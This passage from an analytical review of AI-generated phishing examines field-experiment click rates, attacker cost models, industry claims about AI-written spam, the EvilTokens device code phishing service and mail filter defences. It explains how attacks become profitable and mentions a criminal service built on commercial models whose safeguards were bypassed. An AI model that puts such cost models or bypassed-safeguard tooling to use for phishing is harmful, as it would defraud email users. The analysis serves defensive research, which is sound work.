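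Comparisons between organisations can be misleading because click rates vary widely between campaigns. The generic campaigns had an average click rate of 7.2%, with a standard deviation between campaigns of 6.2 percentage points. The difference between two unrelated campaigns therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.2 ≈ 8.8 points, so two generic campaigns often differ by more than the 6.5-point gap between automated and generic emails at Braunschweig. This makes random assignment within one university important, and it means that a 12.2% rate in one trial and a 10.4% rate in another don't show that the first system writes better emails.

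Braun's team also compared generic emails with spear phishing, which they defined as emails that used information about the organisation or posed as internal messages. The click rate per delivered email was 7.3% for generic emails and 10.5% for spear phishing, a ratio of 1.4. When they averaged the campaigns' click rates instead, the figures were 7.2% and 18.1%, a ratio of 2.5. The second method gives a campaign with 50 recipients the same weight as one with 5,000, so some small spear phishing campaigns must have had very high click rates. Both methods are valid but measure different things, so either ratio alone gives a distorted picture.

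The organisations bought these simulations and helped decide what the emails contained, so the comparison was not randomised. Organisations that chose spear phishing may differ from the others in size, business or confidence in their staff. The significance tests also treat every email as independent, although people in the same campaign received the same text. The effective sample is closer to 96 campaigns than to 68,742 emails, so the published *p*-values are too small.

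Part of the variation comes from the emails, as click rates for the seven kinds of pretext in the dataset ranged from 3% to 12%. Two of the researchers rated how hard each email was to recognise as phishing. They used the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST that considers how many warning signs an email contains and how well its story fits the recipients' work. Click rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, they were 8%, 9%, 7% and 11%. Emails that led to a page asking for data drew about half as many clicks as the others. Braun's team think this is because such emails tend to sound alarming, which puts people on guard.

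Only two of the campaigns' emails went to more than one organisation, one to 15 and the other to five. The data therefore cannot show how much of the variation comes from the organisations and how much from the emails.

Staff also differ between organisations. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 14.1% of people in student jobs clicked, compared with 10.2% of everyone else, and student jobs made up more than a third of the university's workforce. An employer without student workers would probably have had a lower click rate with the same emails. Eran Toch, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, describes experiments with about 5,000 employees of an Israeli institution in which personalised emails drew more clicks and click rates varied between units. Among the 36 organisations in the German-language study, industrial companies had the lowest click rate per email, at 7%, and knowledge-based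 businesses the highest, at 13%. But when Braun and colleagues averaged by campaign, service companies had the lowest rate, so the ranking partly depends on how the rates are averaged.

Click rates can change even within one organisation. TU Braunschweig ran two exercises in 2024 with password-reset emails, and 5.3% of the academic staff and 7.0% of the non-academic staff clicked. The similar human-written email in the later experiment had a click rate of 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have learned to recognise such emails, but also that more people may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts. Inactive accounts lower the click rate even though nobody saw the email.

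The device people use may matter too. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports that in simulations by Hoxhunt, a Finnish company, 19% of people on mobile devices failed the test, compared with about 6% on desktop computers. Small screens hide details such as a link's full address, which could explain the gap. But people also read email on their phones when travelling or in a hurry, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the phone from the effect of the situation.

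Hoxhunt sells phishing training, and its *QR Code Phishing (Quishing) Explained + Printable QR Stickers* offers readers a product demonstration alongside its advice. High failure rates help to sell such a product. The figures may still be accurate, but the company decides which comparisons to publish, and its data come from employers that have chosen to pay for training. The figures are useful for deciding what to test in a randomised trial, but they are weaker evidence of how often employees in general would click.

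## What automation does to the attacker's costs

At Braunschweig, messages that a researcher wrote by hand drew more than twice as many clicks each as those the software wrote. People usually worry about the software anyway because it is cheap. They argue that criminals used to reserve tailored messages for valuable targets because each one took time to write, and that almost anyone becomes worth targeting if a program can tailor a message for a few cents.

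The price of a message is only one part of the calculation. An attacker's profit from a campaign is roughly

profit = *N* × *D* × *K* × *Q* × *V* − cost

*N* is the number of recipients, *D* the share of messages delivered, *K* the click rate per delivered message, *Q* the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker) and *V* the average value of a victim. Field experiments can measure *D* and *K*. Researchers cannot ethically measure *Q* or *V*, because they would have to steal from people. Automation lowers the attacker's costs and may raise *K*, but making emails cheaper does not by itself raise *Q* or *V*.

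### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues estimate that 4,010 automated emails cost about $120, or 3 cents each. About $100 was for renting a graphics processor for 50.5 hours, and the other $20 was for web searches. The processor took about 45 seconds per email, with nearly 60% of that time used to read web pages and turn them into profiles and only a fifth used to write the email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports a much lower cost, 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, partly because it counts only generating the text from facts already in the prompt.

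Czybik's team sent 3,310 of the emails and got 330 clicks. Those emails account for about $99 of the cost, or 30 cents per click. The paper's introduction gives a budget of $150 for the same 3,310 people, which would be 45 cents per click, and does not explain the difference.

The 100 hand-written emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and drew 24 clicks, so each click took about 29 minutes of labour. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, each click cost $16.80, or 56 times the automated cost. At a global average wage of $2.25 an hour, each cost $1.09, less than four times the automated cost. The second figure is probably too low, since few people with a senior researcher's skills work for $2.25 an hour.

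The 3-cent figure leaves out the cost of developing the software and sending the emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending adds another cent per email, because spam filters tend to flag a domain after about 100 emails and a new domain costs about $1.

Among people about whom public information was available, personalisation added about 4.5 clicks per 100 delivered emails compared with generic phishing. Tailoring 100 emails cost $3, so each extra click cost about 70 cents. If a victim is worth $136, the figure that Heiding and colleagues use, personalisation pays off when more than one in 200 of the extra clicks leads to a payment.

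### The fiftyfold estimate

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. Their model calculates profit per hour of the attacker's work:

profit per hour = (*p* × *Q* × *V* − *C*) / *t* − *w*

The click rate *p* is a share of all recipients, *C* is the cost of computing and sending per message, *t* is the labour per message in hours, and *w* is the wage the attacker could earn elsewhere. (The paper's cost formula has the wrong sign before *C*, but its results subtract the cost correctly.) The model rests on these assumptions:

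- The click rates are those of the 101-person experiment, including 54% for both the automated and the expert emails.
- An automated email takes one minute of labour, an expert email 30 minutes and a control email 15 minutes.
- Computing and sending cost 5 cents for an automated email, and sending costs 1 cent for the others.
- A victim is worth $136, an industry estimate.
- The conversion rate is 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. These are the lowest, median and highest rates by industry in legitimate marketing, because the researchers found no credible figures for phishing.
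- The attacker's time is worth either the US or the global average wage.
- Turning a click into money takes no time.

At the highest conversion rate, an email of either kind brings in about $5.80. An attacker using the tool sends 60 emails an hour, for a profit of $342 after the global average wage is subtracted. An expert sends two an hour, for a profit of $9.40, so the tool is 36 times as profitable. At the median rate it is 82 times as profitable, because the expert barely earns more than the wage. At the lowest rate the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless. The paper's table of profits does not include the figure of 50.

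The next table starts from the 36-fold case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Automated, profit per hour | Expert, profit per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $342 | $9.40 | 36 |
| A victim is worth twice as much | $689 | $21 | 33 |
| An automated email takes two minutes of labour | $170 | $9.40 | 18 |
| Every click takes ten minutes of further work | $52 | $7.60 | 7 |
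| The expert spends 30 minutes on one text for all 24 recipients | $342 | $277 | 1.2 |

Labour time matters most, and the last row is closest to what happened in the experiment. The model uses the click rate of a single email that the experts wrote for all their recipients, but it counts 30 minutes of labour per recipient, as if they had written each person a separate email. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that one text would not suit a larger and more varied group. But nobody knows whether separately written emails would also have had a 54% click rate.

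The 15 minutes counted for each control email is even odder, because generic phishing sends one text to thousands of people. Without that time, the advantage over generic phishing is roughly the ratio of the click rates, which was 4.7 in this experiment and about 1.8 at Braunschweig.

Profit per hour is a sensible measure for an attacker who never runs out of targets. Profit per message is more relevant for an attacker who wants to get into a particular company, and by that measure, with the same inputs, the tool is only 1.2 times as profitable as the expert.

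The hourly figures also exclude the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 (260 hours at $62). At the global average wage, the attacker would recover this after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. With the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the break-even point at the highest conversion rate rises to about 16,000 targets, and at the lowest rate the attacker would earn slightly more in an ordinary job. But an attacker willing to work for $2.25 an hour would not value 260 hours of programming at $62 each, and one who rents a ready-made tool avoids most of the expense.

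Heiding and colleagues also write that AI beats the experts at any conversion rate once there are around 5,000 targets. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because at the median rate and 5,000 targets the tool has not yet repaid its cost, while the expert makes a small profit. The tool saves about $1.05 per message compared with an expert on the global average wage, so it needs roughly 15,500 messages to match the expert's profit. Writing that many by hand at 30 minutes each would take one person almost four years of full-time work. The economic model's best evidence for automation is therefore that automation makes campaigns of this size possible.

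### Replies that lead nowhere

The model's last assumption, that a click turns into money without further work, conflicts with an older argument from security economics. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats each person a scammer pursues as an investment that may fail. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from one of them and *C* the cost of pursuing somebody who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

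*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, each of them must bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt for the scammer to profit. In a scam that needs a long exchange of messages, most of that cost comes after the first reply. Herley argues that an absurd story about West African riches therefore helps the scammer, because it puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay.

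A more convincing message could therefore reduce profits. In an invented example, a crude email to 10,000 people gets ten replies, and five of those people pay $1,000 each. A tailored email gets 200 replies, and eight people pay $1,000 each. If handling each reply costs $50 in labour, the crude email earns $4,500 and the tailored one loses $2,000.

The result changes when software also conducts the conversation. At $1 per exchange, the tailored email earns $7,800 and the crude one $4,990. With these numbers, the tailored email is the better choice once an exchange costs less than about $16. The software can be less persuasive than a person if it is cheap enough that wasted conversations stop mattering. Herley makes a similar point about spam, where attackers have little reason to be selective because attacking costs almost nothing.

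The week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests that a language model can hold such a conversation, at least with people who have agreed to keep chatting. Herley's argument also matters less for password phishing, because a fake sign-in page collects passwords without anyone writing a reply.

### Getting the money out

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that password theft has a different bottleneck, which is emptying the account. US rules limit a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the full amount. If a password were enough to move money untraceably and irreversibly, dishonest customers could send their own money to themselves, report a theft and collect the refund. They infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

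Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on by a method the bank cannot reverse. In the paper's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then refunds the victim and reverses the first transfer, which leaves the mule owing the $8,100 that the thief received.

Money mules are scarce because most handle only one transfer. Researchers who studied a single network of infected computers found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. Using them all would take about as many mules. Florêncio and Herley also cite a Cisco estimate of up to 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Criminals offered passwords to accounts holding $10 million for $500, which makes little sense if the accounts are easy to empty. Florêncio and Herley warn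 that these are asking prices and that nobody had observed a sale.

If this is right, the conversion rate in the profit formula falls as a campaign grows. An attacker who can empty only ten accounts a week gains nothing from an eleventh password, however cheaply the software obtained it. In the model by Heiding and colleagues, 5,000 automated emails at the highest conversion rate produce more than 200 paying victims, and the attacker would have to find a way to receive money from all of them.

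Florêncio and Herley limit their claim to the bank accounts of US consumers. According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their own losses. In two thefts from businesses that Florêncio and Herley list, banks reversed most of the transfers, but the thieves kept $200,000 of $2 million and $70,000 of $217,000. The argument about passwords is also weaker for business email compromise, in which an employee who is authorized to make payments orders the transfer.

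Cryptocurrency has since let thieves move money through transfers that no bank can reverse. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that Chinese money laundering networks processed over $16 billion in 2025. It also cites a figure of over $100 billion from a rival, TRM Labs, so the amounts are very uncertain. These networks serve drug cartels as well as fraudsters. Their size suggests that criminals can now buy help with cashing out on a large scale, but the estimates don't show whether a phisher with 200 stolen passwords could afford it.

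AI might also ease the shortage of mules. Thieves recruit them with invented jobs, often as a "clearing agent" for a foreign firm, and a language model could write the offers and answer the applicants. Recruiting mules is a persuasion task much like phishing, but none of the experiments described so far tested it. The bank would still freeze the mule's account once it noticed the fraud.

### Scam revenue with and without AI

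The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports Chainalysis's finding that scam operations with payment links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for other scams. They also received 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. According to the article, romance and investment scams used to need trained staff who could talk to each victim for weeks in the right language, and AI removed that limit. This explanation is close to the answer to Herley above.

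The figures do not establish that AI caused the extra revenue. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis counted known scammers as AI users if they had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Large, successful operations are more likely to buy such tools, so their extra revenue may predate their use of AI. Scammers who paid by card or used free models would have been in the comparison group. The tools also included deepfakes and face-swapping software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of automated text.

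The Next Web concludes that AI helped scammers to reach more people and persuade more of them to pay, but the additional transfers could have come from more victims or from more payments by each one. If the two groups operated for similar lengths of time, 4.5 times the revenue from nine times as many daily transfers means that the average transfer was about half as large. Chainalysis writes more cautiously of "potentially broader victim reach", in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

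A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI seller and compare them with similar operations that had not yet paid one. Blockchains record the date of every payment, so Chainalysis may already have the data for this.

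## AI use observed in real phishing campaigns

Chainalysis could label scammers as AI users because their payments to AI sellers appear on public blockchains. An email contains no such record. Cybersecurity Asia quotes Asaf Cidon, a Columbia University engineering professor who helped lead a study of AI-written malicious email: "we can only see the attack, but don't know how it was generated."

Investigators rely on indirect signs of AI use, and different investigators see different signs. A company that filters email can estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a message. A company that runs a model can read its customers' requests to that model, but not their requests to other companies' models. Security researchers sometimes obtain the software that criminals rent, from which they can learn more about what it can do than about how often it is used.

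### How much malicious email AI writes

Cidon's study was a collaboration between Columbia, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email filtering. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the researchers took hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025, and used software to estimate whether a language model wrote each one.

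The researchers could not check directly which emails were AI-written, so they assumed that people had written those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector labels one of these older emails as AI-written, it is almost certainly wrong. The older emails therefore give its false positive rate, the share of human-written emails that it wrongly labels as AI-written. The researchers also generated emails with AI to test whether the detectors recognised them. They compared three detectors and based their estimates on the most precise one.

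By April 2025, about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise appeared to be AI-written. Barracuda's account does not give the false positive rate, which matters much more for the second figure than for the first. If a text detector labels a share *s* of emails as AI-written, catches a share *h* of those that really are, and has a false positive rate *f*, the true share is

(*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

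The next table applies this formula to the two published shares, as if they were the software's raw output. The error rates are invented, and *h* is 90% throughout.

| False positive rate | True share if 51% are labelled (spam) | True share if 14% are labelled (business email compromise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 16% |
| 1% | 56% | 15% |
| 5% | 54% | 11% |
| 10% | 51% | 5% |

Roughly half of the spam is AI-written under any of these assumptions, but the AI-written share of business email compromise could be a third of the published figure. The researchers call their estimates conservative and chose the most precise detector, so the true false positive rate is probably near the top of the table.

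The check on old emails measures the detection software's mistakes only on emails from 2022. The software could misclassify more human-written emails from 2025 if, for example, more people had begun correcting their English with tools that produce AI-like phrasing. But this would probably have affected both kinds of email, and the AI share rose much faster in spam, which suggests that the software detected a real change in how spammers work.

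The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda recognised as unwanted. If AI helps some emails get past the filter, those emails are missing and the reported shares are too low. Because the researchers counted emails, not senders, a few high-volume spammers could account for much of the 51%.

Neither the spam figure nor the business email compromise figure gives the share of all phishing that AI writes. Much spam is just advertising, and business email compromise, where the AI-written share was one in seven, is one form of phishing among several.

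The AI-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they conveyed about the same sense of urgency. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and have not changed their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). Most recipients in the dataset were in countries where English is widely spoken, so AI may have been most useful to attackers who write poor English.

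Some later accounts broadened the result. The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) puts the AI-generated share at over half of "all spam and malicious emails". It is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary, and the OECD does not present these entries as its official view. If one email in ten were business email compromise and the rest spam, the study's figures would give a combined share of 47%.

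Security companies have made broader claims with less evidence. The software company Kaseya said that AI-generated phishing "became the baseline" in 2025. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), Kaseya cited a figure of 83% from industry research, not a count of its own. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* describes a count by the company itself. Mimecast tested its software on 70,000 human-written and 17,000 AI-generated emails, among other data, and then applied it to a sample of email traffic. But it was estimating how common AI writing is in email generally, so its count includes legitimate messages, such as a customer email that an office worker tidied up with a chatbot, as well as phishing.

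AI-written phishing emails may become harder to count. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* quotes the view that it may be impossible to detect AI text reliably once models write like people. Newer models could then write a larger share of phishing emails while the measured share stayed the same.

### The 54% click rate in industry reports

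Industry reports often give AI phishing a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* attributes both figures to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats them and adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

All three numbers match those that Heiding and colleagues reported for the same quantities in a 2024 preprint, the year before Microsoft's report. The 54% therefore almost certainly comes from their experiment with 101 volunteers, not from attacks on Microsoft's customers.

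A reader of Microsoft's summary could easily assume that the 54% comes from real activity, because it appears next to figures that do, such as the share of account creation attempts made by bots (90% of 15.9 billion). The summary describes the comparison as "a 4.5× increase", which is 54 divided by 12. With 26 people in each of the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14.

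The 12% was for the control email, and the human experts' email did as well as the automated ones. The figures therefore do not show that AI writes better phishing emails than people do, although PC Gamer's headline compares AI emails with "human ones".

The same report gives much less dramatic figures from Microsoft's own investigations. Attackers got in through phishing in 6% of the incidents that Microsoft's response team handled, down from 8% a year earlier (Microsoft, 2025). Other social engineering, which Microsoft counts separately, rose from 8% to 10%, so the two together stayed at 16%. Microsoft could not identify how attackers got in for a fifth of the incidents. The report lists AI-enhanced social engineering as an emerging threat, but much of that passage is a forecast.

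AI-written lures probably explain little of the 32% rise in attacks on user accounts and other identities that Microsoft reports for the first half of 2025. Microsoft writes that the rise may reflect attackers' use of AI to write convincing lures, but its own data show that more than 97% of identity attacks between April and June were attempts to guess passwords, which require no lure. If 100 attacks became 132 and 97% of the 132 were guesses, only about four were of other kinds. Even if all four were new, they would explain only an eighth of the increase.

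### What Google and Microsoft saw

Google has better evidence of who uses AI because it runs the Gemini models and can read what suspicious accounts ask them. It can also compare a group's requests with what the group did next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025 and concentrates on government-backed groups that Google already follows. The group names in the table are analysts' labels.

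| Group | What it used Gemini for | What Google reports about its attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 (origin unknown) | Looking for account credentials and email addresses | Soon afterwards, phishing aimed at all of these accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector |
| Temp.HEX (China) | Compiling details about individuals, including some in Pakistan, and about separatist organisations | No direct use of the research, but similar targets in Pakistan soon afterwards |
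| APT42 (Iran) | Finding official email addresses, researching possible business partners, inventing personas to suit a target's biography, translating | No particular campaign |
| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Profiling security and defence companies, job roles and salaries | A continuing practice of posing as corporate recruiters |

The UNC6418 case has the clearest link between AI use and an attack, because the group asked Gemini about specific accounts and then phished them. Gemini helped to find the addresses, but Google does not report that it wrote the emails. Google's records also cannot show whether the group would have found the addresses without Gemini, or how many recipients the phishing deceived.

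Google writes that attackers can use models for "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation before the attacker sends anything harmful. None of the four case descriptions mentions a model doing this. Google also found that criminals and state groups were interested in AI agents that would automate spear phishing, but it had not yet seen evidence of their use. Overall, it judged that the state groups had become more productive but had not gained "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

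That assessment describes late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It also depends on which users Google can recognise. UNC2970 asked about salaries and job titles, as an ordinary recruiter might, and its questions looked suspicious because Google already knew the group. A new criminal asking the same questions would probably go unnoticed. An attacker using a local model, as Czybik and colleagues did, would send Google no requests.

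Xanthorox, a service on the criminal market, claimed to run its own models. Google found that it relied on openly available software and commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Its customers' requests may therefore have reached companies that keep records, which could help investigators.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports similar preparatory work. Groups used AI to compare remote access tools and to research job markets, so that they could build false personas for particular roles. Microsoft found this especially among North Korean groups such as the one it calls Coral Sleet. This work happens before the attacker sends any message, so an email study like Barracuda's would miss it.

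In another case, Microsoft had to infer the use of AI from what the attackers sent. Sublime Security describes a campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2025, in which attackers tried to steal credentials from US organisations with an image file containing disguised code. Microsoft's AI assistant, Security Copilot, examined the code and listed five kinds of evidence that a language model had written it, including very long descriptive names and an over-engineered structure. Human programmers can write such code too, so this evidence is weaker than a record of the attackers asking a model for it. It also concerns only the file, and does not show whether a model also wrote the accompanying email.

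### EvilTokens

EvilTokens is a phishing-as-a-service operation, in which criminals rent tools and hosting instead of building their own. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, reports that EvilTokens' sellers advertise on the messaging service Telegram and that attackers have used EvilTokens since at least February 2026. The security company Sekoia published a two-part analysis of it in March 2026, and other companies have since published their own observations.

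The service abuses a sign-in method meant for devices such as smart TVs, on which typing a password is awkward. Normally the TV shows a short code, its owner enters the code on Microsoft's website on a phone or computer, and Microsoft signs the TV in. In device code phishing, the attacker starts the sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code on Microsoft's real page, where the victim may also pass a second login check. Microsoft then gives the attacker access to the account, and the attacker never needs the password. Because the page is real, a victim who has learned to look for imitation sign-in pages may not notice anything wrong.

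A code expires after 15 minutes. Attackers used to put the code in the email, so the attack failed if the recipient opened it too late. Microsoft describes a widespread campaign, which it links to EvilTokens, in which software requested a code only when the victim clicked. Microsoft attributes the campaign's higher success rate to this change and to the automation around it. A conventional program can request a code at that moment without a language model.

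According to Microsoft, the attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to the recipient's job, on subjects such as invoices, requests for proposals and manufacturing. *EvilTokens*, by the security company mnemonic, reports that the service uses AI to speed up its customers' work and that its developers also used AI to build it. Over two months, mnemonic saw more attempts at this kind of phishing against its own customers than ever before.

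Microsoft describes in most detail what the attackers did after the break-ins, which it could follow through its own sign-in and mail systems. The attackers got into many accounts but concentrated on a few. They used automated searches of public profiles and company directories to find people in financial or executive roles, then looked through those people's emails for payment details and unpaid invoices.

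This reverses the order in the theatre example, where the attacker chose Marta Lind first and then broke into her mailbox. With EvilTokens, an attacker can break into many accounts and then decide which ones are worth the effort. This order also fits Herley's argument that the labour-intensive part of a fraud comes after the first success, since the attackers saved their most intensive work for the accounts most likely to lead to money.

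Cisco Talos' *ARToken* reports that a control panel EvilTokens customers use combines phishing, long-term access to accounts, email reading, business email compromise and file theft. The researchers examined code that the panel's website served publicly, which shows what customers could do but not how many used each function or how much they stole.

EvilTokens is good evidence that criminals sell AI-assisted phishing to people who could not build it themselves, but much weaker evidence that AI-written emails made the attacks succeed. The service combined those emails with a sign-in method that many people don't recognise as dangerous, and nobody has published a comparison with the same attack using ordinary emails.

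### Careless campaigns

Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, thinks AI has often made attacks weaker. In a talk in Dublin in November 2026, she called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, published on 4 December 2026, takes the same position.

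Larson's main example from phishing is TA4903, a group that specialises in business email compromise and used to impersonate US government bodies with sophisticated messages. Since the group adopted AI, its emails often have not matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have had no text at all. The group makes most of its phishing websites with AI coding tools. These sites tend to be simple, with similar colours and formatting, which makes them easier to recognise.

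Some of these mistakes come more from carelessness than from the models' limits. Czybik and colleagues checked their emails before sending them, but an attacker who never checks will also send the failed ones. The attacker may not mind much, because at 3 cents an email, a campaign wastes little money even if a fifth of its messages arrive blank. However, strange messages could prompt someone to warn the security team.

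Larson's examples are probably more careless than AI-made phishing in general, because investigators can easily identify AI when an email contains an obvious blunder but may mistake a well-made AI email for a person's work. The comparison of TA4903 with its own earlier work avoids part of this problem, but it covers only one group, and Coker gives no click rates from before or after the change.

Larson also argues that perfect English can make a message less believable, because people often make mistakes when they write. The field experiments offer little evidence on this. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, GPT-4 and the professional writer both wrote in polished English, so the trial did not test whether a few mistakes would have helped.

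Proofpoint has also published claims that suggest the opposite. In October, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presented the company's approach to detecting AI-written messages that lack the familiar warning signs. On 13 November, the day Coker's article came out, TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions*, an article about Proofpoint's findings, carried a warning from a new report that AI lets criminals operate at an unprecedented scale.

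The claims about scale and carelessness are compatible, because a group can send more emails while making more mistakes. Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to expand. The claim that AI removes the warning signs is harder to reconcile with hers, but the two may be true of different attackers. Barracuda found fewer grammatical errors in AI-written emails on average, but some groups could still be doing worse than before.

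Sophos (2026), another security company, writes, much as Larson does, that AI has changed the speed of security work more than "the fundamentals of intrusion". Larson concludes that defence remains essentially the same. That follows if defenders face the same attacks more often, but greater volume can matter in itself. If easier tailoring leads attackers to pursue new targets, many of those targets may have no security team. Reports from security companies are unlikely to show this, since most of their data comes from paying customers.

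### Whether real campaigns learn from their results

None of these reports documents a campaign in which software measured how people responded to its messages and used the results to write better ones. The closest claim comes from Barracuda, whose researchers found spam emails that appeared to be reworded versions of one another. They interpret this as a form of A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of a message to different people and keep the one that does best.

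The emails show only that someone sent several versions. The sender may have reworded them because filters block identical copies, without comparing how many clicks each version got. Barracuda mentions both filter evasion and testing, and writes that attackers "appear" to be testing their wording. Wang's list of findings states as fact that attackers use A/B testing.

The dates of the emails could help show whether a spammer was learning from clicks. If so, some wordings should become more common from one wave to the next while others disappear. The same pattern could appear if the spammer were learning which versions get past the filter, so investigators would also need the click rate of each version. A company that records both deliveries and clicks could calculate it.

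Large spam campaigns reach enough people for attackers to compare versions of a message by the clicks each one gets. But the click records would be on the attacker's server, where email companies cannot see them, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't do this.

Rented phishing tools are a better place to look for a function that scores messages, because it would have to appear somewhere in the software. The functions that Cisco Talos highlights in the EvilTokens panel are all for getting into accounts and using them. The attackers in the campaign that Microsoft describes used its results to choose which victims to pursue, not to rewrite the emails.

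Google's report includes a possible case of attackers learning from a detector, though it involves malware rather than phishing. One user uploaded many slightly different samples of a program called HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus tools. Google thinks the user may have been testing which versions the tools would catch. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write part of its code, but Google does not report that a model chose the changes between versions.

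## Tests of detection and other defences

An attacker who tests messages against a detector, as the HONESTCUE user may have done with malware, can change an email's wording far more cheaply than its sending domain. A language model can rewrite an email for a fraction of a cent. A new domain costs about a dollar but has no history, and a copied sign-in page must use an address that the real company does not own. AI-written phishing therefore mainly weakens defences that rely on wording.

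### What a mail filter examines

A mail filter usually combines several signals into a score, then delivers the message, moves it to the junk folder or rejects it.

| Signal | What the filter checks | What changes if every message is fluent and unique |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Whether the message really comes from the domain in the sender's address | Nothing |
| Reputation | The age of the domain and server, how much they send, and past complaints | Nothing |
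| Links and attachments | Whether an address is on a blocklist, where it leads, what a file does | Nothing |
| Wording | Typical phrases, mistakes, urgent demands | Much weaker |
| Similarity to known attacks | Whether other people have received nearly the same message | Much weaker for the text, but not for shared links or senders |
| Contact patterns | Whether the sender has written before and normally asks for such things | Little |

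To authenticate email, the owner of a domain publishes a public key and a list of the servers that may send its mail. The sending server signs each message with the matching private key. The receiving server checks the list and the signature, and whether they match the domain in the sender's address. If the theatre's contractor has set this up, an attacker can't simply put the contractor's address on an email to Marta Lind. But the attacker can register a similar domain and set up authentication for it.

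Later in the example, the attacker writes to a colleague from Lind's own mailbox. Authentication, reputation and contact history now make the message look legitimate, and only the request to pay into a new account is unusual.

According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), filters that use keywords, sender reputation or metadata (information about a message other than its text) do much worse on emails that a language model has reworded. Rewording can explain this for keyword filters, but it does not change the server that sent the email, so any decline in the other filters must have another cause, such as test emails without realistic sender data.

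*PiMRef* (2025) describes a detector that compares the identity an email claims with stored facts about real organisations, such as the domains they use. Better writing does not help an attacker pass this check, because the claimed identity is still false. The check has less information to use if the claimed organisation is not in the store, and it does not help if the attacker is using a stolen account.

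### What existing filters caught

At TU Braunschweig, the university's commercial spam filter and a combined network security system flagged one of 3,949 phishing emails, or 0.03%. It is unclear what this figure measures, because the university had exempted the sending server from filtering so that the emails would arrive, and Czybik and colleagues do not describe a separate test without the exemption. The total of 3,949 also matches none of the groups in their tables.

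If the filter scored the emails while the exemption applied, it may have skipped some checks or treated the server as trustworthy. If the researchers ran the emails through the filter separately, the result is better evidence of how it judges the wording, but a real attacker's server would still have a different reputation. Either way, 0.03% is not an estimate of how often filters stop such attacks.

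The campaign's 3,410 personalised emails, including those written by hand, came from only 12 invented senders, an average of 284 each. Czybik's team point out that a filter could have used the senders' names as a reliable signal. An attacker can easily avoid this by using more senders.

The emails in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues were not exempt from filtering, and the participants' email providers blocked none of the 51 AI-written ones. In pilot tests, providers did block several ordinary phishing emails. With 51 emails, the true blocking rate could still be as high as 7%. The researchers seem to have learned about blocked emails from delivery failure notices, which are not sent when a filter moves a message to the junk folder. Some of the 23 people who received an AI-written email and did not click may therefore never have had it in their inbox.

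### Language models as detectors

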